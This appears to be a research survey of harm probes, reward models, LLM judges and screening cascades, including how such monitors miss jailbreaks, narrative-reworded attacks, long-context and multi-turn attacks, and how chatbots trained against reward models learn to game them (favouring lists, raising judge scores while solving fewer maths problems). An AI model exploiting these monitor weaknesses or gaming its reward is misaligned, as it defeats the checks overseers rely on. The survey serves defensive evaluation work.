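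In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained 55 probes on Llama 3.1 8B, one for each kind of harm, with only ten harmful prompts per probe. The words that most raised the weapons probe's score included "terrorism" and "security", but also "the", "Halifax" and "experience". Average accuracy was about 90% on familiar data. On a mix of HarmBench prompts and school maths problems, where guessing would get 50%, it was 60% or 65%, depending on which part of the model the probes used. Telling a request for a weapon from a maths problem ought to be easy, so these probes had learned very little about harm in general.

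### Are the probes or the training data to blame?

When all the harmless prompts come from one source and all the harmful prompts from another, a probe can use any difference between the sources to predict the label. Alpaca's prompts are mostly commands, such as "Give three tips for staying healthy", while ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions. A probe could therefore do well on held-out data by telling questions from commands. It would then fail to flag the harmful prompts in HarmBench and AdvBench, which are mostly commands, and would flag harmless questions in Dolly. This fits the results fairly well, but Dolly contains many questions and no probe flagged more than 21% of it, so sentence form can't be the whole explanation.

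Wang and colleagues conclude that learning superficial patterns is inherent to probing, because they saw the same failures with other classifiers and other layers. But all of those probes were trained on the same kind of narrow data, so the failures could come from the data rather than from probing itself.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained similar probes on a much wider mix of 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. The harmful ones included plain requests, jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety training) and prompt injections (hostile instructions hidden in emails or other material that the model processes). Fomin left out one dataset at a time, trained on the others, and tested on the one left out. For probes on the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the two studies give these shares of harmful prompts caught:

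| Training data | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca and ForbiddenQuestions | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Alpaca and BeaverTailsEval | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Fomin's mix, without the test dataset | 42.8% | 90.8% |
| The same mix, using the final token before the reply | 65.0% | 97.7% |

The wider mix also reduced false alarms on Dolly to 0.4%. So much of the failure in *False Sense of Security* comes from the narrow training data, and the token the probe uses matters too. (The better token for HarmBench was much worse for one set of prompt injections, where the share caught fell from 71% to 29%.)

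But part of the improvement depends on the similarity between HarmBench and AdvBench. When Fomin tested on one, the other was still in the training data. When both were left out of training, accuracy on these harmful requests fell from 71.1% to 44.6%, not far above that of the Alpaca and BeaverTailsEval probe. A wide mix of training data seems to help most when it contains something like the new data.

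Across all the datasets, the probe's AUROC was 0.996 on familiar data and 0.912 on unseen datasets. For the other three models Fomin compared this way, the drop ranged from 8 to 16.5 points. An AUROC of 0.912 is far better than guessing, but anyone who saw only the 0.996 would expect an almost perfect filter.

Some of the remaining drop probably arises because hidden states contain information about which dataset a prompt came from. A simple classifier could identify the dataset from them 89% of the time. Six datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so for those, knowing the source is enough to predict the label. But the drop also appears in mixed datasets. On one that was half malicious, accuracy was 94.5% when the probe had trained on part of it and 69.1% when it hadn't.

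Fomin tried seven standard remedies, and none raised accuracy on unseen datasets by more than 0.7 points. One of them, removing the 16 directions in the hidden states that best identified the dataset, raised accuracy by 21 points on one dataset, lowered it by 34 on another, and lowered it slightly overall. Information about harm and information about the source seem to overlap, so a developer can't simply delete the source information without losing some of the information about harm.

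Other kinds of evaluator had trouble with the same collection. Llama Guard caught 97.4% of the plain harmful requests but only 28.9% of the jailbreaks. Fomin's probe, with its threshold set to give a similar false-alarm rate, caught 64.7% of the plain harmful requests and 59.5% of the jailbreaks. Two small encoders built to detect prompt injections did worse. One caught none of the plain harmful requests, which it wasn't built to detect, and the other flagged 82% of harmless prompts.

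### Asking the model to classify first

David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, got better results on unseen datasets by following the user's message with a short instruction to classify it as malicious or benign. They trained the probe on the model's hidden-state vector at the end of that instruction. The model then discarded the instruction and answered the user normally. The method used 29 extra tokens.

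Averaged over nine unseen datasets, this raised AUROC by 3.8 points on Llama 3.1 8B, 3.2 on Gemma 4 12B and 0.6 on Qwen3.5 9B, where there was less room to improve. HarmBench improved more than most:

| Model | AUROC, no instruction | AUROC, with instruction | Caught at 1% false alarms, no instruction | Caught at 1% false alarms, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81 | 0.91 | 24.2% | 44.8% |
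| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.89 | 0.93 | 31.0% | 47.2% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.85 | 0.92 | 16.8% | 62.0% |

Even without the instruction, these probes ranked HarmBench prompts above harmless ones fairly well, so the low recall in Fomin's earlier test may be partly due to a threshold that didn't suit HarmBench. With the instruction, the probes still missed 38% to 55% of the harmful prompts at the strict threshold.

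The instruction improved AUROC about as much when it asked the model to choose between "A" and "B", without explaining the letters, as when it used meaningful labels. The meaningful labels did matter at the strict threshold, where the lettered version on Llama caught only 4.5% of HarmBench, far less than with no instruction.

These results show that a probe with varied training data can avoid the near-total failures in *False Sense of Security*. They don't show that the probe has stopped reacting to alarming words, because the harmless prompts in the comparison were mostly ordinary chat and instructions. David and Fomin don't claim that their probe detects true harmfulness. The approach is also a step closer to an LLM judge, since the model is asked to judge the text and the probe replaces only the written verdict.

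### Harmless prompts that sound harmful

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested linear probes on XSTest, which matches 250 safe prompts with 200 unsafe ones that use the same alarming words, so the words don't give away the label. Tsatsos trained the probes on four base models (language models without chat training) and tested them on types of prompt left out of training. For comparison, Tsatsos also trained classifiers that saw only the text.

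The probes had AUROCs of 0.878 to 0.931, depending on the model, which is 0.15 to 0.20 higher than the best text-only classifier (0.728). This shows that probes can do more than count words. Training on matched prompts probably helped, because alarming words were no longer a useful clue.

The lead shrank on prompts from another source. Tsatsos took the probes trained on XSTest and applied them to OR-Bench, which has 655 toxic prompts and 1,319 that sound harmful but aren't. Their AUROCs were 0.669 to 0.840, against 0.640 for the text-only classifier, so the lead was between 0.03 and 0.20. At their default threshold, the probes flagged:

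- 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts
- 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful
- 0% to 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions

The last figure shows how a probe can look safe in testing and annoy users later. A developer who measured false alarms only on ordinary instructions would expect hardly any, but the probe would often flag harmless questions from a nurse asking about overdoses or a novelist asking about poisons. OR-Bench's labels come from automated moderation and will contain some errors, but errors would have to be very common to explain false-alarm rates this high.

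Thresholds didn't transfer between datasets either. A threshold that Tsatsos set to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. A developer therefore needs some labelled examples from real traffic to set the threshold, even if the probe needs no further training.

### Reusing a probe after the model changes

A company that updates its chatbot would like to keep its old probes. Hidden states from unrelated models aren't interchangeable, but Tsatsos found that a probe often keeps working on a model's direct successors. He applied the probes from the four base models, unchanged, to two successors of each: the developer's chat version and a reasoning model that DeepSeek had made by training the base model on another model's written reasoning.

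AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027 on XSTest and between −0.015 and +0.053 on OR-Bench, even though the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe prompt had rotated by 17° to 35°.

A 30° rotation should reduce AUROC only modestly. If the two classes form equal round clouds, a probe whose direction is off by an angle θ keeps cos θ of the separation between them, or 87% at 30°. This would lower an AUROC of 0.90 to about 0.87. The actual losses were smaller, probably in part because movement at right angles to a linear probe's direction doesn't change its score.

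The false-alarm rate was less stable than the ranking. On the reasoning models, the transferred probes flagged 38% to 68% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are harmless, compared with 29% to 42% on the base models. So a developer may be able to keep the probe after an update but should set the threshold again.

Reinforcement learning could also make a chatbot's hidden states drift away from those a head was trained on. In a preliminary check, Tsatsos compared base models with versions trained only by reinforcement learning and found that their hidden states were almost identical, with cosine similarities of at least 0.9998. He therefore left those versions out of the main study. Longer or more aggressive training could produce more drift, and he tested prompts, not the responses that reinforcement learning is meant to change.

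### Longer inputs

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Because training on very long prompts takes a lot of compute, the researchers trained most of the probes on short prompts and tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens. In the long attack prompts, a harmful request appeared before, after or within a large amount of ordinary code.

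| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Probe using the highest-scoring tokens | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Probe using the highest-scoring short window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
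| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a judge | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% |

The linear probe fails because averaging the token scores dilutes the attack, as it can dilute a short harmful passage in a response. If a prompt of 900,000 tokens contains 100 harmful tokens that each score 5, and the rest each score −1, the average is −0.999, barely above the −1 it would be without the harmful tokens. An attention probe can give the harmful tokens more weight, but hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens with small weights can still outweigh them.

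Taking the highest score avoids dilution but increases the risk of false alarms, because a longer prompt has more chances to produce a high score by accident. If each position had a one in ten million chance of a false alarm, a prompt with 900,000 positions would have about a 9% chance of one. As a compromise, Kramár and colleagues took an attention-weighted average over each run of ten tokens and used the highest average. This did about as well on long prompts as training on them directly, which required 22 times the resources.

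Rewording remained a problem. The chosen probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash both missed 8.6% of the short, plainly worded attacks. When another model had hidden the same kinds of attack in a narrative, the probe missed 42.5% and Flash missed 20.7%. The researchers used a judge to check that the reworded prompts still led to harmful answers. This comparison is probably the fairest measure here of how much more a good probe depends on wording than Flash does. The probe also missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns, the kind of case on which one small encoder did worst.

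These probes monitor only what users write. Kramár and colleagues leave probes for the model's outputs to future work.

### What carries over to responses

Reward models trained on preference pairs are partly protected from learning the source of the data. Both responses in a pair usually answer the same prompt and come from the same dataset, so neither the topic nor the dataset indicates which one people preferred. With a linear head, anything the two embeddings share cancels out in the difference between their scores. The head can still learn shortcuts from features that differ between the responses, such as length, an apology or a confident tone.

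The limited evidence fits this. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, the head on a frozen backbone was never very accurate, but the gap between it and the fine-tuned model was no larger on new data than on familiar data. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) lists identical scores for the frozen model, so those scores were probably reused from Yang and colleagues and shouldn't count as a second experiment.

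Fine-tuning doesn't guarantee better transfer. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) reports that large reward models trained on a weaker model's preference labels did well on familiar data but failed to transfer to other preference datasets. Training had probably shifted their internal representations towards features of the source data. Penalizing large shifts from the original representations improved transfer and kept accuracy on familiar data competitive. Freezing the backbone goes further by preventing any shift.

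Probes trained on responses labelled safe or unsafe lack the protection that pairs provide. If most of the harmful responses come from one chatbot and most of the safe ones from another, a probe can learn to recognise the chatbot rather than harm. Even with a balanced mix of sources, wording can lead a probe to rate safe responses as unsafe and unsafe ones as safe. A refusal often repeats the request, as in "I can't help you build a pipe bomb", so it contains alarming words but is harmless. A calm, technical answer can give dangerous instructions or state a fatal dose without using any alarming words.

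*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) gives an LLM judge rules for several cases like these, because keyword matching often misclassifies them. A disclaimer followed by the requested instructions counts as compliance, and so does a story that contains the harmful details. A response on the same subject that leaves out the usable details counts as a refusal. LLM judges can also misclassify such cases. In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025), the first judge for detecting refusals wrongly flagged partial refusals and refusals followed by general information, so the researchers rewrote its instructions.

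Tests of probes on such responses are scarce. Shah and colleagues coloured the words of a few prompts and responses by their probes' scores. In the weapons example, words such as "weapons", "chemical" and "attack" consistently scored high, though a news summary or a refusal could contain all three. Khatri and colleagues (September 2026) still tested each of their probes only on the dataset it was trained on. Running their AEGIS 2.0 probe on WildJailbreak prompts, or the reverse, would have taken almost no extra work and shown whether either probe worked beyond its own dataset.

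The best evidence that a probe can generalise to new responses is still Jiao and colleagues' finding that SIREN outperformed Llama Guard 3 on the written reasoning in Think. But Think doesn't vary the wording while keeping the meaning fixed. Researchers have tested other evaluators this way, by rewriting responses as stories or adding an apology, and found large errors. No published study appears to have tested embedding-based reward models this way.

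Such a test would need four responses to each prompt, with a harmful and a harmless response each written in both alarming and neutral language. A probe that detects only wording would get half of them right, as would one that detects only the topic of the prompt. For a reward model, the most revealing comparison is between the harmful response in neutral language and the harmless one in alarming language, because a head that relies on wording would score the harmful response higher every time.

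## What happens when responses are chosen for their high scores?

A reward model that ranks most pairs of responses correctly can still choose badly from a large set. The highest-scoring of 500 responses is usually both good and overrated, and the overrating can account for a large share of its score.

Suppose that true quality has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the score equals true quality plus an independent error with the same average and spread. If both follow a normal distribution, the better of two responses gets the higher score 75% of the time, which would be respectable for a reward model. Among 500 responses, the best has a true quality of about 3.0 on average. The one with the highest score has a true quality of only about 2.15 on average, because error makes up half of its score of about 4.3. With a perfect score, choosing from only about 40 responses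 would give the same quality.

Choosing the highest-scoring response still helps here, and choosing from more responses always helps more. Now suppose that one response in 100 has an odd feature that the reward model badly overrates. These responses are average in quality but always get the top score.

| Responses to choose from | Best true quality | Score of the pick | True quality of the pick | True quality of the pick, with odd responses |
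|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 0.98 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.64 | 1.32 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 0.65 |
| 500 | 3.04 | 4.29 | 2.15 | 0.01 |

With 500 responses, at least one is almost certain to be odd, so choosing the highest-scoring one is no better than picking at random. Pairwise accuracy falls only from 75% to 74.5%, because odd responses appear in just 2% of pairs, so a developer who checked nothing else would miss the problem.

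### Overoptimisation

Overoptimisation means selecting so hard for a score that true quality gets worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) first measured this systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a gold-standard reward model with six billion parameters to define true quality, trained smaller reward models on its preferences, and selected responses with the smaller models. As selection became stronger, true quality first rose and then fell, both with best-of-N and with reinforcement learning.

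For best-of-N, true quality followed the curve *d*(α − β*d*), which peaks at *d* = α/(2β). The constants α and β depend on the reward model, and *d* measures how far selection moves the responses away from the chatbot's usual ones, with *d*² = ln *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N*. At *N* = 500, *d* is about 2.3. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of *N* up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results well for *N* up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data gave better results.

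Gao and colleagues attribute α mainly to ordinary noise, as in the first example above, and β mainly to failures on responses unlike the training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Deliberate attempts to mislead a classifier are a harder test than ordinary selection, and Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may not hold for such attempts.

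The same problem appears with newer models. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a reward model choose among a chatbot's answers to school maths problems. As the number of answers grew, the share of correct picks peaked at 79.3%, then fell to 71.5% with 512 answers. On harder reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. These answers are either right or wrong, so the result doesn't depend on a golden reward model.

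In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured how much training data helps. They trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the best true quality each could reach by choosing from up to 8,192 responses. The gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each tenfold increase in data added a little less than the one before. They also found that the problem behaves much like picking from independent normal variables with noisy feedback, which supports using the first example as a rough guide.

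All of these reward models were fine-tuned. A head trained on a frozen backbone may benefit even less from extra data. When Yang and colleagues increased the training pairs for such a head from 40,000 to 400,000, it became no more accurate on held-out pairs from the same collection.

### Averaging ten heads

One common defence is to train several reward models and average their scores, in the hope that they make different mistakes. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) found that averaging and similar methods improved the final result of best-of-N by up to about 30%, and by up to about 75% when a quarter of the training labels were wrong.

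Sun and colleagues tested whether this also works for embedding-based reward models. They averaged their 12,000 small heads in groups of ten. Half of the heads were boosted trees and half were small neural networks, and training and testing them all had taken less than a day. The experiment covered harmlessness and helpfulness, responses from three language models, four levels of label quality and five amounts of training data, with five runs of each combination. Each test prompt had 500 responses to choose from.

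Averaging improved the results significantly. Boosted trees generally gained more than neural networks, and the gain shrank when about 95% of the labels were correct.

Sun and colleagues attribute the improvement to more conservative scores, rather than to the effects of model size that Gao and colleagues had measured. But lowering every score by the same amount wouldn't change which response is chosen, so averaging can only help by changing the order, as it does when one head gives a response a very high score and the other nine don't. This is ordinary noise reduction, and it fits the finding that averaging helps less when labels are clean, since the heads then have less noise to learn.

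The experiment shows that averaging helps small heads recover a golden reward model's ranking from noisy labels. It can't show that people would agree with that ranking, because the golden model's scores were also treated as true quality, as in the group's main comparison. The responses were fixed in advance, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when a chatbot is trained to raise the average score.

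### Errors that averaging can't remove

Averaging helps less when the heads share more of their error. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) uses a standard formula for this effect. If each of *J* scores has an error variance of σ², and the errors have an average correlation of ρ, the average score has an error variance of σ²(1/*J* + ρ(*J* − 1)/*J*). As *J* grows, the first term shrinks, but the second approaches ρσ².

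In the first example, with 500 responses and no odd ones, averaging ten heads would have these effects:

- If their errors are independent, the true quality of the pick rises from 2.15 to 2.90.
- If the correlation is 0.5, it rises to 2.44, and even an unlimited number of heads would only reach 2.48.
- If the errors are identical, it stays at 2.15.

A correlation of about 0.5 between judges' errors may be realistic. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four judges provided only about as much information as 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.56. The true correlation may be lower, because the test measured errors against another learned judge, and any mistake by that judge looks like an error that all four share.

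Averaging the scores of several heads on one embedding can reduce errors that arise in training the heads, but it can't restore information that the embedding has lost. Each head computes its score from the embedding alone, so their average depends only on the embedding too. With linear heads, the average is itself a linear head whose weights are the averages of the others'. If a safe answer and a fatal one differ only in the dose of a drug, and the backbone gives them almost the same embedding, every head will give them almost the same score. Averaging those scores can't separate the two answers, however many heads there are.

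Agreement between the heads doesn't reveal such errors either. If all ten overrate a response by 2 points, their scores are the same as if the response were 2 points better and they had rated it accurately. Afrin and Shihab prove that a developer can't distinguish these cases using the scores alone, so the developer needs labels from outside the group.

Experiments with fine-tuned reward models point the same way. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five versions of a language model from scratch and fine-tuned each version five times as a reward model. Reward models that came from the same pretrained version tended to overrate the same top-ranked responses. When the researchers used them to choose summaries, the picks beat the original chatbot's summaries 85.3% of the time with a single reward model. Averaging five from the same pretrained version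 raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five from different versions raised it to 90%. (A larger reward model judged the summaries, and it had learned from the same preference data, so it may share some of their errors.)

Even using reward models with different backbones didn't remove every shared error. After a chatbot was trained by reinforcement learning to raise its average helpfulness score from five reward models, about half of its answers were lists, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. The reward models had all learned to score lists highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar failure with several language models as judges. Late in training, the judges' combined score kept rising while the chatbot got fewer maths problems right.

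The direct evidence on shared backbones is mixed. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), three linear heads on one language model did about as well as three separate reward models. But the golden model came from the same family as the reward models, so the test could easily miss errors they all shared. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites another study in which reward models with separate adapters resisted reward hacking better than separate linear heads did.

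A developer can get more varied errors by putting heads on two or three different backbones, but each extra backbone has to process every response, which cancels much of the reduction in computation. A developer can also penalise unusual responses. Yu and colleagues trained a small network to predict a reward model's hidden states on typical responses, then subtracted a penalty from the score when the prediction was poor. With 512 answers to choose from, this raised the share of correct picks from 71.5% to 81.1% on the school maths problems and from 1.7% to 11.0% on the harder reasoning tasks. On the harder tasks, choosing by the penalty alone reached 22.1%, so including the reward model's score lowered accuracy.

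The penalty should work best against odd responses like those in the second example, whose embeddings are probably unusual. It is unlikely to catch the answer with the wrong dose, because that answer's embedding is ordinary.

### Updating the head during training

A chatbot's responses change during reinforcement learning, but retraining the whole reward model at every step to keep up would take too much compute. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* describes R2M, a method that uses less compute by freezing an existing reward model's backbone and updating only the parts on top of it. These include the head and a new attention component that combines the backbone's embedding with the chatbot's current hidden states.

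R2M uses no new human labels. At each step, the chatbot writes several responses to a prompt and the reward model scores them. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses become a preference pair, which R2M uses to update the head and the attention component. An extra term in the loss spreads the scores further apart, because the responses become more alike as training continues.

The table gives win rates after training with one reinforcement learning method. The dialogue figures are adjusted for length.

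| Reward model during training | Llama 3 8B, dialogue | Qwen2.5 3B, dialogue | Pythia 2.8B, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 22.9% | 15.5% | 42.3% |
| Fixed | 28.4% | 21.9% | 75.3% |
| Only the head updated | 31.0% | 23.2% | 66.9% |
| R2M | 34.5% | 24.8% | 81.6% |

Updating only the head helped a little on dialogue but did clearly worse than a fixed reward model on summaries. The full method did best on all three. A second reinforcement learning method gave very similar results. The attention component needs training to be useful, since adding it without training lowered Llama's win rate to 24.4%, below that of the fixed reward model.

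Training the reward model on its own scores can reinforce its errors. If it overrates lists, the top-scoring response will often contain one, and the update will make the head score lists even higher. This could explain the poor result on summaries, where training used about 20 times as many responses as on dialogue. But fine-tuning the whole reward model on labelled pairs beforehand lowered the summary score by about as much, so the cause isn't clear.

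R2M seems to have avoided this, at least on the data tested. Its accuracy on held-out dialogue pairs rose from 72.3% for the original reward model to 77.4% after training with Qwen and 78.6% with Llama. The gain is surprising for a method that uses no new labels, and it suggests that the chatbot's hidden states added useful information.

Fresh human labels would be a safer source of corrections, and Meta collected them between rounds of training for Llama 2. Gao and colleagues estimate from their reinforcement learning formula that retraining the reward model between rounds reduces the losses from unfamiliar responses but not those from ordinary noise. A useful next experiment would update only the head on a few hundred fresh labels per round. If the summary score still fell, the reward model's own judgments could not be the only cause.

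## When should an LLM judge take over?

For a chatbot that answers millions of messages, it usually makes sense to score every response with a cheap classifier and send only the suspicious ones to an LLM judge. This avoids most of the cost of judging every response, but harmful responses that the classifier passes never reach the judge. A small service can often afford to run the judge on everything.

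### What it costs to rate a response

Jeon and colleagues timed their encoders and Llama Guard 4 on a machine with eight V100 graphics cards, rented for $22.03 an hour. The first two columns of figures are their results for batches of eight responses. The last two are calculated from the speed and the rental price.

| Model | Responses per second | Median latency | Time for a million responses | Cost per million |
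|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ettin, 150 million | 244.8 | 3.6 ms | 1.1 hours | $25 |
| Ettin, 400 million | 101.3 | 9.4 ms | 2.7 hours | $60 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 1.31 | 718 ms | 212 hours | $4,670 |

The latencies seem to be the time for a whole batch divided by eight, so a user would wait about 29 milliseconds for the smaller encoder and almost 6 seconds for Llama Guard 4. With one response at a time, the median latencies were 16 and 917 milliseconds. The 187-fold difference in speed may also overstate the usual advantage of encoders. Llama Guard 4 processed responses hardly any faster in batches of eight than one at a time, which suggests that the setup didn't suit it.

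A head that runs on embeddings the chatbot has already computed takes even less compute. The small network that Sun and colleagues used takes about 1.2 million arithmetic operations per response, while an encoder with 150 million parameters takes a few hundred million per token.

### Screening first, judging second

In a two-stage design, or cascade, a classifier that needs little compute scores every response, and a stronger model rechecks the ones the classifier flags. Kramár and colleagues trace the idea to a 2001 system for finding objects in images, which used a quick test to rule out most candidates before running slower ones.

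Suppose a chatbot writes a million responses and 48,000 are harmful, about the same share as in Jeon and colleagues' test. Their 400-million-parameter encoder flags 13.4% of responses and catches 85.4% of the harmful ones, so:

- About 134,000 responses go to the judge, including 41,000 harmful ones.
- About 866,000 go straight to users, including 7,000 harmful ones that the judge never sees.

A judge as slow as Llama Guard 4 would take about 28 hours to rate the flagged responses, compared with 212 hours for all of them. The encoder adds less than 3 hours.

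The second stage also removes false alarms. On the same test, the SorryBench judge caught 88.8% of harmful responses and wrongly flagged 3.2% of safe ones. Used alone on the million responses, it would catch 42,600 harmful ones and raise about 30,000 false alarms. As a second stage, it would catch 36,400 and raise about 3,000 if its errors were independent of the encoder's. They probably aren't, because different models often flag the same harmless but dangerous-looking responses, so there would be more false alarms than this. The cascade can catch at most the 41,000 harmful responses that reach the judge.

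Lowering the encoder's threshold sends more of the harmful responses to the judge, but each additional one takes more judge calls than the last. Jeon and colleagues report only one threshold for each encoder, so the last two rows below are rough estimates. They assume that the scores of harmful and safe responses follow normal curves consistent with the larger encoder's AUROC and its measured results.

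| Encoder and threshold | Harmful responses caught | Responses sent to the judge | Harmful responses never reread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million, as tested | 58% | 48,000 | 20,000 |
| 400 million, as tested | 85% | 134,000 | 7,000 |
| 400 million, lower | 90% | 260,000 | 4,800 |
| 400 million, lower still | 95% | 570,000 | 2,400 |

At the tested threshold, the judge evaluates about three responses for each harmful one it receives. Raising the share of harmful responses caught from 85% to 90% requires it to evaluate almost 60 more responses for each additional harmful one, and going from 90% to 95% requires about 130. A developer who needs to catch 95% would benefit more from improving the first stage than from lowering the threshold.

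### A cascade on frozen embeddings

Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, tested a cascade whose first stage closely resembles an embedding-based reward model. It was meant to detect eight chatbot behaviours that may harm users psychologically over time, such as claiming to have emotions or encouraging people to replace human relationships. For the first stage, they trained a linear classifier for each behaviour on frozen OpenAI embeddings of responses, using labels from an LLM judge. They set this stage to catch at least 90% of true cases, and the cascade flagged a response only if the judge agreed. One person labelled the test responses.

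| System | Precision | Recall | F1 | Judge calls saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifiers | 76.3% | 74.2% | 0.744 | 100% |
| LLM judge | 80.1% | 77.9% | 0.771 | 0% |
| Cascade | 86.0% | 76.1% | 0.791 | 73% |

These figures are averages over the eight behaviours. The test had only about 900 labels and several of the behaviours were rare, so the cascade's lead over the judge may be due to chance. Linear classifiers on frozen embeddings came within 0.03 of the judge's F1 at almost no cost, which is more informative than the cascade's lead.

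Adding the judge helped the linear classifiers much more on real conversations. The researchers estimate that 38% of the classifiers' flags were right on excerpts from Replika, a companion chatbot, compared with 76% of the cascade's flags. These estimates are imprecise because they are based on 100 human labels, but the gap is large.

A cascade saves more when the behaviour is rarer. On WildChat, a large collection of ordinary chatbot conversations, the first stage removed the need for 97.1% of the judge calls. The researchers didn't label the responses it cleared, so nobody knows how many cases it missed. (They also report that the cascade flagged 1.5% of WildChat responses and the judge alone only 0.4%. If every flag needs the judge's agreement, this shouldn't happen, so one of the figures is probably wrong.)

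### Which responses to escalate

A developer can also set two thresholds and escalate only the cases between them. Kramár and colleagues accept the probe's verdict for prompts with very low or very high scores and use Gemini 2.5 Flash for the rest. Sending Flash about 8% of the prompts gave a lower error than using either model alone, though the error bars are wide. The researchers put the cost at about 2% of running Flash on everything. That is lower than the share of prompts sent to Flash would suggest, and the paper's summary doesn't explain the difference.

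In a cascade with two thresholds, the first stage's verdict stands when its score is above the upper threshold or below the lower one, and the LLM judge decides the rest. This is more accurate than using the judge alone only if the first stage is confidently right in cases where the judge would have been wrong. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found very few such cases. The stronger judge usually repeated the errors that the small first-stage judge was most confident about, so the cascade saved money without gaining much accuracy.

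A weak first stage saves little or no money. In *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a small judge agreed with a strong one on 34% to 66% of items, depending on the benchmark. To keep 97% of the strong judge's accuracy, the cascade had to send 92% to 100% of items to the strong judge.

One rule for preference pairs is to escalate to a judge when the two scores are close. Close scores may mean that the responses are about equally good, in which case a judge can't help much. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) found that this rule captured only 5% of the possible gain, while asking the first judge for a confidence interval and escalating when it was wide captured 26%.

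Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, instead escalated pairs whose embeddings lay far from those of the training pairs. Their reward model was a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B that read both responses together, and the judge was DeepSeek-R1. These are the accuracies on RewardBench:

| Pairs sent to the judge | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Running time |
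|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8% | 89.4% | 90.0% | 107 seconds |
| 9.2% | 76.8% | 89.8% | 93.7% | 245 seconds |
| 42.5% | 81.2% | 90.0% | 97.0% | 609 seconds |
| All | 85.8% | 91.1% | 96.9% | 1,113 seconds |

The judge helped a lot with difficult chat and reasoning but hardly at all with safety, where it was less than 2 points better than the reward model to begin with. Sending it a random 42.5% of the pairs gave higher safety accuracy (91.6%) than choosing pairs by uncertainty. A developer with a good reward model may therefore want to use the judge mostly for helpfulness. The time savings were also proportionally smaller than the reduction in judge calls, partly because the judge took longer over unusual pairs.

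*SafeRoute* (2025) trains a separate router to recognise cases that a small guard model gets wrong and a larger one gets right, which are the only cases where escalation is useful. But the router needs its own training examples and can fail on new kinds of text.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's system, the best-documented of this kind. The system blocks help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so it covers a much narrower range of harm than a general safety score, and it doesn't rate helpfulness. Anthropic generates training examples from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what the chatbot may and may not help with.

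Cunningham and colleagues replaced separate checks of prompts and responses with a classifier that reads each response together with its prompt, because some responses are recognisably harmful only in context. The new classifier was more robust but cost 50% more to run. They then put a smaller language model in front of it, which escalated about 10% of traffic. The smaller model cost a third as much per exchange, but it processed every exchange and accounted for about 77% of the total cost, so they needed a far cheaper first stage to save much more.

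#### The probe

The final system's first stage is a linear probe on the chatbot's own hidden states. It takes input from every layer and produces a new score for each token as the chatbot writes, so the system can stop a response partway through. Two changes to the training made the probe much more accurate.

The first was smoothing, which during training averages the probe's scores over the last 16 tokens. If 15 tokens score −1 and one scores 8, the average is −0.44, so a single odd token doesn't trigger a flag. In deployment, the system uses a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number.

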